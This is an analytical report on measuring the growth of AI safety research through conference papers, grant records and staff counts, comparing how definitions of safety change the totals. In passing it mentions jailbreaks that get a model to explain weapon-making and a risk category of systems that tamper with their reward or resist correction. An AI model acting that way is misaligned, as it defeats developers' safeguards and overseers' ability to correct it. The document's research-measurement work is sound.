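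Safety and reliability made up about 12% of the universities' papers and 16% of the companies', after Strauss and colleagues divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. These shares are much higher than those at the conferences, mainly because the corpus contains only generative AI papers and its definition of safety and reliability includes ordinary testing, privacy and bias. Anyone recalculating the shares from the study's summary tables needs to know that the "All Generative AI" row appears to leave out the safety papers, since it adds up to the study's total of 9,439 only when combined with the safety row.

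The study is less informative about growth than the conference counts because its main results pool all the years. It does show that alignment and testing papers from companies increased from 2020–2022 to 2023–2025. But Strauss and colleagues found signs that the institutions published fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons. If so, publication counts could miss growth in safety research inside companies.

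Strauss and colleagues are mainly concerned that companies study models before release and neglect what happens once people use them. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with selected high-risk areas, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. This fits with Silva and Oduro's finding that less than 1% of safety papers draw on deployed systems. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a focus on existential risk, though their counts are only consistent with that explanation and don't test it. They recommend giving outside researchers access to data on how people use AI products.

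The 4% and 6% figures are probably too low, because they come from another keyword search. The medical terms, for example, were "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search would miss a paper about a chatbot giving medical advice to patients unless the paper used one of those words.

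## How definitions decide whether fairness, privacy and robustness count as safety

Most teams that count AI safety papers try to include work on getting language models to behave as their developers intend. They disagree about whether to include work on fairness, privacy, robustness and interpretability. The table gives each team's rule. The "three-conference count" is the one in which a language model sorted papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

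| Count | Fairness | Privacy | Robustness | Interpretability and explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Safety, if the paper is about bias in a system or its data | Mostly left out | Safety | Safety |
| Stanford HAI | Responsible AI, under fairness | Responsible AI, under privacy | No keyword of its own; attacks count under security and safety | Responsible AI, under transparency |
| Roytburg and Miller | Ethics | Ethics | Safety | Safety, though "transparency" is an ethics keyword |
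| Three-conference count | Ethics | No class of its own | Some adversarial robustness is safety; other reliability work is separate | Interpretability is safety; explainable AI is separate |
| Silva and Oduro | Ethics, unless the paper treats a language model's bias mainly as a frontier safety problem | Privacy-preserving learning is ethics; extracting training data from language models is safety | Reliability for narrow vision models; safety for language models and agents | Safety if it gives general insight into how models work; ethics if it explains decisions to the people affected |

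Under ETO's rule, a method that makes a lending model meet a particular standard of fairness usually counts as safety research, but a paper about which standard is right does not. ETO also excludes research agendas, so the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" probably wouldn't count.

Some subjects, such as machine unlearning, don't fit any of the columns. Stanford HAI lists unlearning under privacy, while Silva and Oduro include it in the name of one of their safety groups. They also gave their model worked examples of borderline cases. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 safety papers and placed unlearning under "system misspecification", the risk that designers misunderstand what a system is for or needs to do.

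### One corpus under five definitions

Silva and Oduro labelled both safety and ethics papers in one corpus, so their figures isolate the effect of a definition better than comparisons between teams that searched different papers. They report that fairness stayed near 40% of ethics papers and privacy near 22%. Applying those percentages to the ethics totals for 2020 and 2025 gives rough counts of fairness and privacy papers, which can be added to the safety papers to estimate how many would count as safety under broader definitions.

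| What counts as safety | Papers, 2020 | Papers, 2025 | Share, 2020 | Share, 2025 | Growth of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and Oduro's safety class | 34 | 1,282 | 0.5% | 6.4% | 13 times |
| Safety and privacy | 104 | 1,549 | 1.5% | 7.7% | 5.1 times |
| Safety and fairness | 161 | 1,767 | 2.3% | 8.8% | 3.8 times |
| Safety, privacy and fairness | 231 | 2,034 | 3.3% | 10.1% | 3.0 times |
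| Safety and all ethics | 352 | 2,495 | 5.1% | 12.4% | 2.4 times |

Broadening the definition lowers the growth multiple from 13 to 2.4, even though the papers and their labels stay the same. The gain in percentage points changes much less, from about 5.9 under the narrowest definition to 7.3 under the broadest. The claim that safety research gained six or seven points of conference share is therefore roughly true under either definition, while "13-fold growth" is true only under the narrowest, shown in the top row.

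The table has no row for robustness because Silva and Oduro don't give yearly counts for their reliability class. Papers on privacy make up almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML, while ethics papers at FAccT and AIES are spread across subjects such as governance and accountability.

### The same papers sorted twice

Silva and Oduro classified many of the same papers as Roytburg and Miller. Matching by title, venue and year, Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of the 5,446 papers that Roytburg and Miller had kept from the venues both teams covered.

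| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Silva and Oduro: safety | Ethics | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 9.6% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 81.1% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 18.3% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The two teams mostly agree on what ethics research is. They agree on only about 514 of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety. Silva and Oduro's model labelled roughly 583 of the others reliability, 604 general machine learning and 181 ethics. (The explainability label doesn't appear in Roytburg and Miller's 2025 prompt, so it presumably comes from a later version of their data.)

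The 583 reliability papers are a straightforward difference in definition, since Roytburg and Miller count robustness as safety whatever the model.

The 604 general papers are harder to interpret. Silva and Oduro say that these use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in conservative reinforcement learning, where a system that learns from rewards is kept close to behaviour it has good data on. But the older agenda in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was wider than theirs. Roytburg and Miller note that two of its five problems were safe exploration (learning by trial and error without doing damage) and robustness to distributional shift (coping with conditions that differ from training). Much of the research on both would probably fall outside Silva and Oduro's safety class. One model or the other may have misclassified some of the 604 papers, but some are likely to be about problems that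 safety researchers themselves listed as safety problems in 2016.

The real overlap may be smaller than 27.3%, because the comparison uses labels from Silva and Oduro's lenient first round. They later dropped 31% of their safety candidates. If the 514 overlapping papers were dropped at the same rate, about 354 would remain, or 19% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers.

The comparison also starts from papers that Roytburg and Miller kept, so it can't show which ones they missed. Silva and Oduro's first round found 3,172 safety papers, but only about 680 of them are in the matched set. Roytburg and Miller didn't have the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, which might explain about 700 of the unmatched papers, and failed title matches might explain another 200. That leaves roughly 1,600 papers that Roytburg and Miller's filters seem to have rejected even though their definition of safety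 was broader. Silva and Oduro later dropped some of these as borderline, but probably not most.

Roytburg and Miller's test of their keywords was unlikely to reveal this problem, because they drew the safety papers for the test from the same surveys they had used to choose the keywords. The 91% recall they measured is therefore probably too high. A broad definition can easily produce a smaller count than a narrow one if it is applied using keywords that miss relevant papers, while the narrow one is applied to every abstract.

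The disagreement is mostly at the general conferences. Silva and Oduro's model classified more than 95% of the matched papers from FAccT and AIES as either ethics or safety, but only 37.3% of those from NeurIPS, the largest conference in the corpus.

### From image attacks to chatbot attacks

Silva and Oduro classify adversarial robustness research by the system being attacked, so they count chatbot jailbreaks as safety research and attacks on image classifiers as reliability research.

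If a lab published five papers on image attacks in 2021 and five on chatbot jailbreaks in 2025, it would have five safety papers in each year under ETO's definition, but none in 2021 and five in 2025 under Silva and Oduro's. The lab may have had the same staff and used much the same method in both years, an automated search for small changes to an input that make a model fail.

The same thing can happen to a whole field. Let $a$ be the share of all papers that study attacks and robustness, and let $m_t$ be the fraction of those papers that are about language models in year $t$. Under this rule, attack research adds

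$$s_t = a\,m_t$$

to safety's share. Suppose $a$ stays at 4% while $m_t$ rises from 5% to 60%. Safety's share then rises from 0.2% to 2.4%, a twelvefold increase, although the share of papers on attacks and robustness hasn't changed at all. (These numbers are invented.)

The three-conference count seems to use a similar definition of safety. It includes 105 safety papers for 2020 to 2022, while Stanford HAI counted 668 on security and safety. Stanford HAI covered three more conferences, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

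Definitions also decide which interpretability research counts as safety. Silva and Oduro put after-the-fact explanations of a narrow model's decisions under reliability, and research on how models represent information under safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point out that interpretability methods have existed since the rise of deep learning, often under the name "explainable AI", and that the term "mechanistic interpretability" became prominent only recently. They noticed a related change in research on training agents in simulated environments. Earlier papers mostly gave technical motivations, while recent ones explicitly mention aligning a system's goals with human ones.

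Some of the measured growth may well be an artefact. Machine learning as a whole moved to language models after 2022, and if the rule for classifying papers as safety research depends on the type of model, part of that move will appear as growth in safety research.

But a lab that makes this switch has arguably changed its subject. An altered image makes a classifier give a wrong label, whereas a jailbreak gets a capable model to do something it was trained to refuse, such as explaining how to make a weapon. The possible damage from a jailbreak grows with the model's knowledge and abilities. The defences also differ, since developers can train a chatbot to refuse requests or filter what it writes. Researchers often apply old tools to a new problem, and a count of work on the new problem should rise when they do. The company policies that Silva and Oduro followed are also concerned with dangerous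 capabilities, which a narrow image classifier doesn't have.

Their data give a rough limit on how much of the growth the attack rule can explain. Removing every subject that involves attacking, constraining or evaluating models, including many unrelated to earlier image research, leaves about 28 safety papers in 2020 and 513 in 2025. Safety's share would still have grown about sixfold. But about 417 of the remaining 2025 papers are on interpretability and monitoring, so the problem also affects the sixfold figure to some extent.

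A better test would add the reliability papers back in and track their share each year. If that share fell as safety's rose, researchers probably moved from reliability to safety. A steady share would mean the safety papers came from somewhere else. The three-conference team has a reliability class and has published its data, so anyone could run this test.

For now, it seems reasonable to read the narrow counts as evidence that many more papers study the safety of language models. They are weaker evidence that researchers as a group put more of their effort into preventing AI from failing or causing harm, because some researchers were already doing that with other kinds of model.

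### Comparing 2022 with 2025

Definitions have their most visible effect in the years after ChatGPT's release, when one count shows a flat share and another a sixfold rise.

| | Responsible AI papers (Stanford HAI) | Safety papers (three-conference count) |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, AAAI, FAccT, AIES | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS |
| Papers in 2022 | 696 | 48 |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,521 | 744 |
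| Growth in papers | 2.2 times | 15.5 times |
| Papers gained | 825 | 696 |
| Share in 2025 | about 8% at each general conference | 6.1% |
| Growth in share since 2022 | roughly none | 6.3 times |

The two counts gained similar numbers of papers, but their growth multiples differ widely, mainly because one started from 696 papers and the other from 48.

The difference in venues matters little. FAccT and AIES publish mostly responsible AI research, and they grew more slowly than the general conferences, from 279 papers to 444 in Silva and Oduro's corpus. If Stanford HAI's keywords matched the same fraction of those papers in 2022 as in 2025, the other four conferences had about 520 responsible AI papers in 2022 and 1,250 in 2025. On that estimate, responsible AI papers at those four conferences grew 2.4 times, as did all accepted papers there, so responsible AI's share stays at about 8% with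 or without the specialised venues.

Dilution under the broad definition explains much of the difference, but not why the broad share stayed at 8%. Safety papers gained about five percentage points in the three-conference count. A broad count that started at 8% and included all of them would have reached about 13%, or 1.6 times its starting level. For the total to stay at 8%, either the rest of responsible AI lost about five points, or Stanford HAI missed much of the new safety research.

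The rest of responsible AI probably didn't shrink that much. Silva and Oduro found that the share of ethics papers, which include most work on fairness and privacy, rose slightly between 2020 and 2025. A more likely explanation is that Stanford HAI's count misses papers, since it has no keyword for alignment training, which makes up a fifth of the papers in the three-conference count.

The shift from image attacks to chatbot attacks may also have contributed. Stanford HAI's keywords cover attacks on any kind of model, and its count of security and safety papers grew 2.2-fold, slightly slower than the conferences. This is roughly what one would expect if research on attacks kept a steady share while its targets changed. The figures can't confirm this explanation, because Stanford HAI doesn't report which kinds of model the papers attacked.

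### The case for a broad definition

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh object to treating AI safety as mainly about existential risk, the danger that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. They think this framing may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the existential predictions against safety measures in general. They see AI safety as a continuation of existing safety engineering for aircraft, medicines and computer networks, though they don't want to diminish research on existential risk.

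"AI Safety for Everyone" supports a broad definition of AI safety with a literature review. The review searched Web of Science and Scopus in November 2023 for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from 11 influential papers. This gave 2,783 papers, of which the review kept the 383 that had a clear motivation to make AI safe and were not tied to one narrow application. Of its eight risk categories, the most common was noise and outliers, meaning errors or unusual cases in the data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that tamper with their own reward or resist correction.

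The review shows that many peer-reviewed papers on ordinary failures have a safety motive, but it is weaker evidence of how much of safety research they make up. A search for "robust" will find papers on noise and outliers, because statisticians have long used the word in that sense. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the review also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on existential risk appears. The field therefore looks broad in the review partly because of the search terms and sources used.

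Silva and Oduro object to the narrow definition of safety because of how it treats racial harm. They also found that the company policies behind it differ. Most have no threshold for discrimination, but Nvidia's covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review, also uses broader categories, including malfunctions and risks to society as a whole. A team that wants to follow official usage could therefore defend either a broad or a narrow definition.

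Researchers can also classify papers by venue instead of defining the subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, did this for ethics. Their 1,770 ethics papers are the proceedings of FAccT and AIES, while their 1,780 safety papers come from the earlier review and a search of work by 35 labs and other researchers. They found that the two literatures share concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, which makes it harder to justify giving each paper a single label.

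Their corpus suits a comparison of themes, but the same rule would measure growth poorly. By Silva and Oduro's count, about two-thirds of ethics papers appear at machine-learning and language conferences, so a count based on FAccT and AIES would miss most of them. The safety total would depend on which labs the team knew about and when those labs opened.

### The case for a narrow definition

The main worry about a broad definition is that it counts ordinary technical progress as safety. A 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing". They found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become generally more capable, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one. Silva and Oduro cite this argument as their reason for keeping reliability separate.

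Almost any improvement in machine learning makes some system more reliable, so a count of safety papers based on a loose enough definition would track AI research as a whole. ETO's broad definition partly avoids this by excluding general improvements in accuracy, and papers that rely heavily on better benchmark results are less likely to qualify.

Even a narrow definition includes some papers that would probably exist if nobody were worried about misaligned AI. Alignment training is one of the largest subjects in both narrow conference counts, and its methods, such as RLHF, are now standard practice.

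The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an older collection, tried to deal with this by looking at motive. It gathered research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. One of its maintainers described papers by Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, as "very borderline". The maintainer thought the work was good but would have happened even if nobody had been motivated by transformative AI safety.

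This test is meant to identify research that exists because of concern about advanced AI, a distinction that would interest a funder. It is very hard to apply because abstracts rarely reveal why someone did the work, and nobody can observe what the same researcher would have done without the concern. It can also exclude useful research because the researcher did it for the wrong reasons. Hendrycks, for example, led an influential agenda that counts robustness as safety and also co-authored the paper on safetywashing.

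Another reason not to rely on a single total, under any definition, is that the goals it combines can conflict. Stanford HAI reports recent studies in which training methods meant to improve one aspect of responsible AI consistently made others worse. For example, improving privacy reduced fairness. If these goals conflict, adding privacy papers to fairness papers doesn't measure overall progress on safety. Separate yearly counts would let readers choose which subjects to combine. Stanford HAI already publishes them for fairness and privacy, but not for robustness, which causes the most problems in the comparisons above.

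## Grant titles and abstracts

Grant records show what researchers plan to do and how much money they have for it, often a year or more before the first paper appears. Counting grants also avoids one of the worst problems with counting papers, which is that the total number of papers has grown so fast. *Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023) found that the US government awarded about 3,200 AI grants a year between 2017 and 2022, with no upward trend. ETO's count of AI articles more than doubled over the same years.

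The main drawback of public grant records is that they usually contain only a title, an abstract and some administrative details, and applicants write to suit a funder. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that funders mostly ask about public benefits, so applicants have little reason to discuss harms. In one experiment, nanoscience researchers had to list risks when applying to a UK research council, and most described minor ones such as laboratory safety.

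### NSF computing grants, 2018 to 2022

The closest thing to a count of safety grants is *Trust Issues*, a study by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation. It is unrelated to the Georgetown paper of the same name on NIST's 13 terms. FAS wanted to know how much AI funding went to trustworthy AI in the computing directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds university research.

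FAS searched NSF's award database for nine terms, including "machine learning", "computer vision" and "RL" (reinforcement learning), and found about 1,000 grants for each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022, many of them not about AI. It drew 100 at random from each year, read their titles and abstracts, and sorted the grants by hand. FAS counted four categories as trustworthy AI: interpretability, robustness and safety, fairness, and privacy. The other categories were for grants that aimed to make AI more capable, grants that applied it to another field, and grants that weren't about AI.

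About 10% to 15% of AI funding went to trustworthy AI each year, with no clear trend. Robustness and safety received about 6%, and fairness and interpretability about 2% each. Including grants with trustworthy AI as a secondary aim raises the five-year share to roughly 18%.

These figures use a broad definition. Robustness and safety share a category, so the totals don't show how much, if any, went to work on loss of control. FAS's example for the category is a project on training data that helps an image model learn useful patterns instead of misleading ones.

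NSF's dedicated trustworthy AI programmes accounted for about $20 million a year, or about 2.5% of the nearly $800 million for AI across the agency, so most of the grants that FAS identified probably came from general programmes. Counting only grants from programmes with "safe" or "fair" in their names would have missed them.

### Privacy and the trend

Privacy is the only one of the four areas that clearly grew in the sample. According to the FAS summary, its share of AI funding rose from 0.1% to about 5%, while the detailed findings give a rise from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022. FAS could not explain the increase, which began around 2020.

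The table shows what this does to the total if the other three areas stay at their five-year averages.

| What counts | 2018 | 2022 | Growth of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness, fairness and interpretability | about 10% | about 10% | none |
| The same three and privacy | 10% to 11% | 15% to 16% | about 1.5 times |
| Privacy alone | under 1% | 5% to 6% | at least 5 times |

These grants would show no growth under ETO's definition, which leaves out most privacy research, but growth of about 50% under NIST's, which includes it. Adding privacy research has the opposite effect on conference papers, where it lowers the growth multiple.

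The second row also conflicts with the finding that the total had no trend. If privacy gained five points and the total stayed level, the other areas combined must have lost about five points, yet FAS saw no trend in any of them. Most likely, the samples were too small to show changes of this size.

### What 100 abstracts can show

Suppose that 60 of the 100 abstracts in one year were about AI, and that 12% of those, or about seven grants, were about trustworthy AI. The standard error of a share $p$ estimated from $n$ grants is

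$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times 0.88}{60}}\approx 0.042$$

The 95% margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the true share could be from about 4% to 20%. The margin would be seven points with 80 AI grants and ten with 40.

Even these margins are too narrow, because FAS estimated shares of money, and one large grant can change the result a lot. If the standard deviation of grant sizes equaled the average size, 60 grants would be only as informative as 30 grants of equal size, and the margin would be about 12 points.

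With 60 equal-sized grants per year, a line fitted through the five years would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points on the change from 2018 to 2022. The share could therefore have nearly doubled even if the data show no trend. The five-year average is more reliable, with a margin of about four points.

The rise in privacy's share of funding is based on very few grants. In a sample of 60 grants, an average-sized one would be 1.7% of a year's AI funding, so a 0.1% share could only be one very small grant, and a 6% share is about four average ones. If there were four privacy grants in the first and last years combined, chance alone would put all four in the same year about 12% of the time. The years in between add some support, but a larger sample could easily change the multiple.

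Sorting errors are a further problem. FAS describes many of its sorting decisions as judgment calls and reports no test of whether two people would make the same ones.

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

The FAS data end in September 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. The clearest change in NSF funding after that was a new programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES). Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), offered $10 million for about nine awards in each of 2023 and 2024. NSF ran the programme with Open Philanthropy and a linked funder, Good Ventures, and Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million.

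The call's definition of safety included robustness to extreme events, monitoring for unexpected behaviour, and the problem of systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to the usual meaning of misalignment. It excluded projects that would make systems safer mainly by making them more accurate. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, which makes up a large part of the safety research in the narrow conference counts.

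NSF announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, in late 2023. Most of the 11 projects were about machines in the physical world or about reinforcement learning. They included a system that monitors robots and self-driving cars and intervenes when necessary, stress tests for autonomous vehicle software, and ways to keep power systems safe in rare conditions. Another aimed to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data. Only two were clearly about generative AI: a Harvard project on mathematical guarantees for systems like ChatGPT, and one at UCLA and the University of Illinois on checking the safety of what models generate.

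A team using Silva and Oduro's narrow definition would probably classify those two as safety research and most of the others as reliability research. The programme is good evidence that NSF began funding research under the name of safety, but much weaker evidence that it began funding research on the risks of highly capable models.

According to GovCIO Media & Research, NSF spent over $800 million on AI in fiscal 2023, including funding for about 500 new projects. The first SLES awards were small by comparison, worth about 1.4% of that sum.

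All 11 project titles contain "safe" or "safety", but only Harvard's contains "AI safety", so a title search for that phrase would have missed the other ten, even though the programme was devoted entirely to the subject. A search for "SLES" would find many more, because applicants were told to start their titles with it, but it would find nothing from before 2023.

### Counts after 2022

As of late 2026, no team seems to have published a yearly count of awards with "AI safety" in the title for the US, the UK, the EU or Canada. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026), a comparison of countries, records only whether each government has dedicated funding for AI safety research. Other counts cover AI as a whole, such as the European Research Council's *Frontier research for Artificial Intelligence*, which found 1,048 projects from 2007 to 2022.

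The European AI & Society Fund's *How Public Money is Shaping the Future Direction of AI* found that 30.3% of the EU's AI-related calls for proposals mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics. This describes what the EU asked for, not what it funded, and a passing mention was enough for a call to be counted.

The trend in British funding can depend on which programme labels are counted. The UK AI Security Institute chose 20 projects from over 300 applications for its grants on "systemic" AI safety, and *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* (Computer Weekly) put the budget for that first phase at £4 million. In March 2026 the institute awarded £27 million to 60 alignment projects, from more than 800 applications, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026). Funding grew almost sevenfold between these two rounds, but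 it fell slightly if the comparison starts with the £31 million that the UK government had earlier given to a programme on "responsible and trustworthy AI".

The number of awards in such a programme also depends more on its budget than on researchers' interest. Both British rounds funded fewer than one application in 12. The number of applications would be a better guide to interest, though it would include applications from people who redescribed existing work to qualify.

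### Building a series from award databases

Most of the data for a proper series are public. NSF's *Award Search Overview* explains how to download every award by fiscal year. The OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* used records from 13 funding sources in eight countries and the EU, including NSF, UK Research and Innovation, the EU's CORDIS database and Canada's main science funder. The Canadian funder's data didn't cover the whole period, so a series for Canada might have to start later.

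A team could begin with the OECD's rule for finding AI projects, which would supply the denominator, the total number of AI projects. A project counts if its abstract contains one unambiguous term, such as "computer vision", or at least two ambiguous ones, such as "neural network", which can also mean a network of brain cells. Searching for a single phrase would miss too many projects. *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (2020) found only 1,075 NSF awards containing "artificial intelligence" in the 20 years to 2017. Schoeberl and Dohmen, who used a commercial database's subject labels, counted about 8,800 NSF grants for AI from 2017 to May 2023. The field's growth probably doesn't fully explain this 25-fold difference in grants per year.

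The next step would be to label the AI grants under both a narrow and a broad definition. Estimating a 12% share to within three points would take a sample of about 450 AI grants a year, which may be most of those in NSF's computing directorate, so it would make more sense to label all of them with a language model and check a random sample from each year by hand. Awards from special calls like SLES should be reported separately, since they start and stop with the programme.

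Some details of the records could distort the totals:

- Universities working together can submit separate proposals for one project. The 11 SLES projects involve 18 institutional roles, so they could appear as up to 18 awards.
- The amounts are commitments, not spending, and recent records arrive late, as AI Analytics warns. NSF also cancels awards. The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025) reported more than 400 cancellations by that April.
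- NSF has been making far fewer awards. Its education directorate had made only 45 at one point in fiscal 2026, compared with an average of 500 by the same point in 2021 to 2024, according to the AAU, an association of research universities. The number of safety awards could fall while their share rises.

### Wording that follows the funder

Applicants adapt their language to the funding call, which would be the hardest problem for such a series. One SLES abstract, CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, repeats a 31-word sentence from NSF's call, changing only "high-stakes" to "complex", so a classifier applied to it would partly be classifying the call's wording.

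Diversity-related language is an extreme example of this. The share of new NSF awards with such terms in their abstracts fell from 34% in 2022 to 9% in 2025, according to DeepAudit, a non-profit whose data appeared in the Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001*. The fall began under President Biden, but most of it came under President Trump, whose administration opposes diversity programmes. The terms had previously become more common. The Washington Examiner's *Government science grants increasingly promote 'woke' ideas, study finds* covered an earlier study by Leif Rasmussen, now DeepAudit's technology director, which found at least one of seven such terms in 2.9% of grants in 1990 and 30.4% in 2020.

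The fall could mean that NSF stopped funding certain projects, that applicants dropped the words, or both. Rasmussen said researchers might be pursuing the same ideas in different terms.

Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, provide better evidence of rewording. A study described by the BMJ Group compared the 2024 and 2025 abstracts of 1,967 grants. Diversity-related words disappeared at ten times the rate of other words. Since these were the same grants, a change in which projects received funding can't explain the difference. An NIH employee told Government Executive (2026) that a grantee whose report contained "diverse perspectives" might have to justify the phrase or replace it with one such as "various perspectives".

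NSF climate grants show a similar pattern. Grist (2026) found that awards mentioning "climate change" fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, while "extreme weather" became more common. NSF approved fewer climate grants, but researchers also avoided the phrase "climate change."

Higher Ed Dive's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding* reported that NSF screened grants using a list from a 2024 Senate report that included "discrimination", "prejudice" and "minority". An AI fairness abstract about a hiring algorithm that rejects minority applicants could easily contain all three. If researchers now describe such work as improving reliability, a keyword count would show fairness research shrinking and robustness research growing. A person reading the abstracts would make fewer mistakes of this kind. FAS, for example, did not count a grant as fairness research just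 because its abstract promised to recruit researchers from underrepresented groups.

The word "safety" has also become politically sensitive. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on bias or disinformation (Fortune, 2025). The US institute at NIST also dropped "safety" from its name, and FedScoop reported that its research consortium did the same about a year later. NIST said that much of the consortium's earlier work would continue. In the EU, by contrast, the agency HaDEA (2026) still used the term "trustworthy AI" at a 2026 workshop it organised for EU-funded projects.

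Nobody seems to have measured whether researchers changed their AI safety vocabulary in response to funders. The SLES call gave them a reason to use the word "safety" in 2023, and the later renamings may have given American researchers a reason to avoid it. A team could test this by comparing successive abstracts from the same researchers, much as the NIH study compared versions of the same grant. If the methods and systems studied stay the same while "robust" becomes "safe" and later "secure", then changes in the count reflect the funder's vocabulary.

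## Research groups and researchers that are new, renamed or relabelled

The study of medical grants compared the same people's work before and after a change in wording. Doing the same for AI safety requires a list of people to follow. Most counts of people in AI safety start from organisations already known for it. These counts roughly show how fast those organisations have grown, but they can miss a university lab that publishes many safety papers without calling itself a safety lab.

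### Staff at AI safety organisations

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that the AI safety field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. Two people who each spend half their time on safety make one FTE. Technical research doubled from 300 to 600 FTEs, and non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy, grew from 100 to 500.

McAleese used Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, to find 70 technical and 49 non-technical organisations working on AI safety. He estimated staff numbers from their websites. For non-technical organisations with wider interests, he guessed what fraction of the staff worked on safety. By fitting growth curves, he estimated that the number of technical organisations had grown by 24% a year since 2010 and their staff by 21%.

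His tables give only one staff figure per organisation, so he presumably drew the curves as if each had been the same size since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, would have had 30 safety FTEs every year since 2010. If so, the staff curve mostly reflects founding dates. It would also count some job changes as growth, because a person who left an older group in 2023 to start a new one is counted only in the new one, and so only from 2023.

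The same tables suggest that the original 2022 estimate was too low, because McAleese's figures for the organisations that already existed in 2022 add up to about 680 FTEs.

| Type of work | 2022, estimated at the time | 2022, calculated from the 2025 tables | 2025 tables | Growth since the original estimate | Growth using only the 2025 tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 386 | 604 | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
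| Non-technical | 100 | 294 | 489 | 4.9 times | 1.7 times |
| Total | 400 | 680 | 1,093 | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |

The calculated figure for 2022 is probably too high, because many of the older organisations have presumably hired since then. Growth at the listed organisations was therefore most likely between 1.6-fold and 2.7-fold. The fivefold growth in non-technical work seems to come largely from a more complete list. The non-technical total also includes many people who don't do research, such as 50 FTEs at the European AI Office (a regulator) and 20 at Pause AI (a campaign group).

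About 15 of the active entries on the technical list are university groups, with roughly 130 FTEs, or just over a fifth of the total. Of the 30 technical organisations founded from 2023 onwards, the only clear university group is Shi Feng's at George Washington University, with three FTEs. It is much more likely that the list misses new university groups than that universities started almost none after ChatGPT's release.

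A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, commented that McAleese's post really measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". In his experience, many academics work on safety without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. He also thought CHAI had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, not the 10 that McAleese gave. McAleese agreed that he had used staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the whole field.

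Founding dates are hard to interpret for university groups. The entry for Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor who had worked on computer security for many years, gives 2020 as the founding year, presumably because McAleese judged that her research had become relevant to AI safety by then. When a professor changes subject gradually, any founding date depends on a judgment about when to relabel their work as AI safety. A count of new groups is supposed to help show how much of the growth is relabelling, but it already relies on such judgments.

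McAleese also looked at Google Scholar, where researchers choose the subject tags on their own profiles. He found 45 people with the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and over 300 in 2025. He took this as evidence of growth, but the count also rises when someone already in the field adds the tag, such as a law professor who has studied technology regulation for twenty years.

### Safety papers from outside the dedicated organisations

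Even the higher estimate, that technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025, is far too low to explain the 15.5-fold growth in safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS over the same years. The researchers who counted the papers also checked who had written or funded them, and most of the growth came from outside the organisations they tracked.

The team listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders, then searched for their names on the first page and in the acknowledgements of each safety paper. A language model checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers had a confirmed link to a name on the list.

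In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known link to a safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 safety papers whose text the team could retrieve had one. Papers without a known link rose from 4 to 804, which accounts for about 85% of the total increase.

This result is striking because the team defined a connection broadly. A university paper counted if its acknowledgements credited a grant from Open Philanthropy, which appeared in 120 papers, or a mentoring programme such as MATS. Papers by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also counted.

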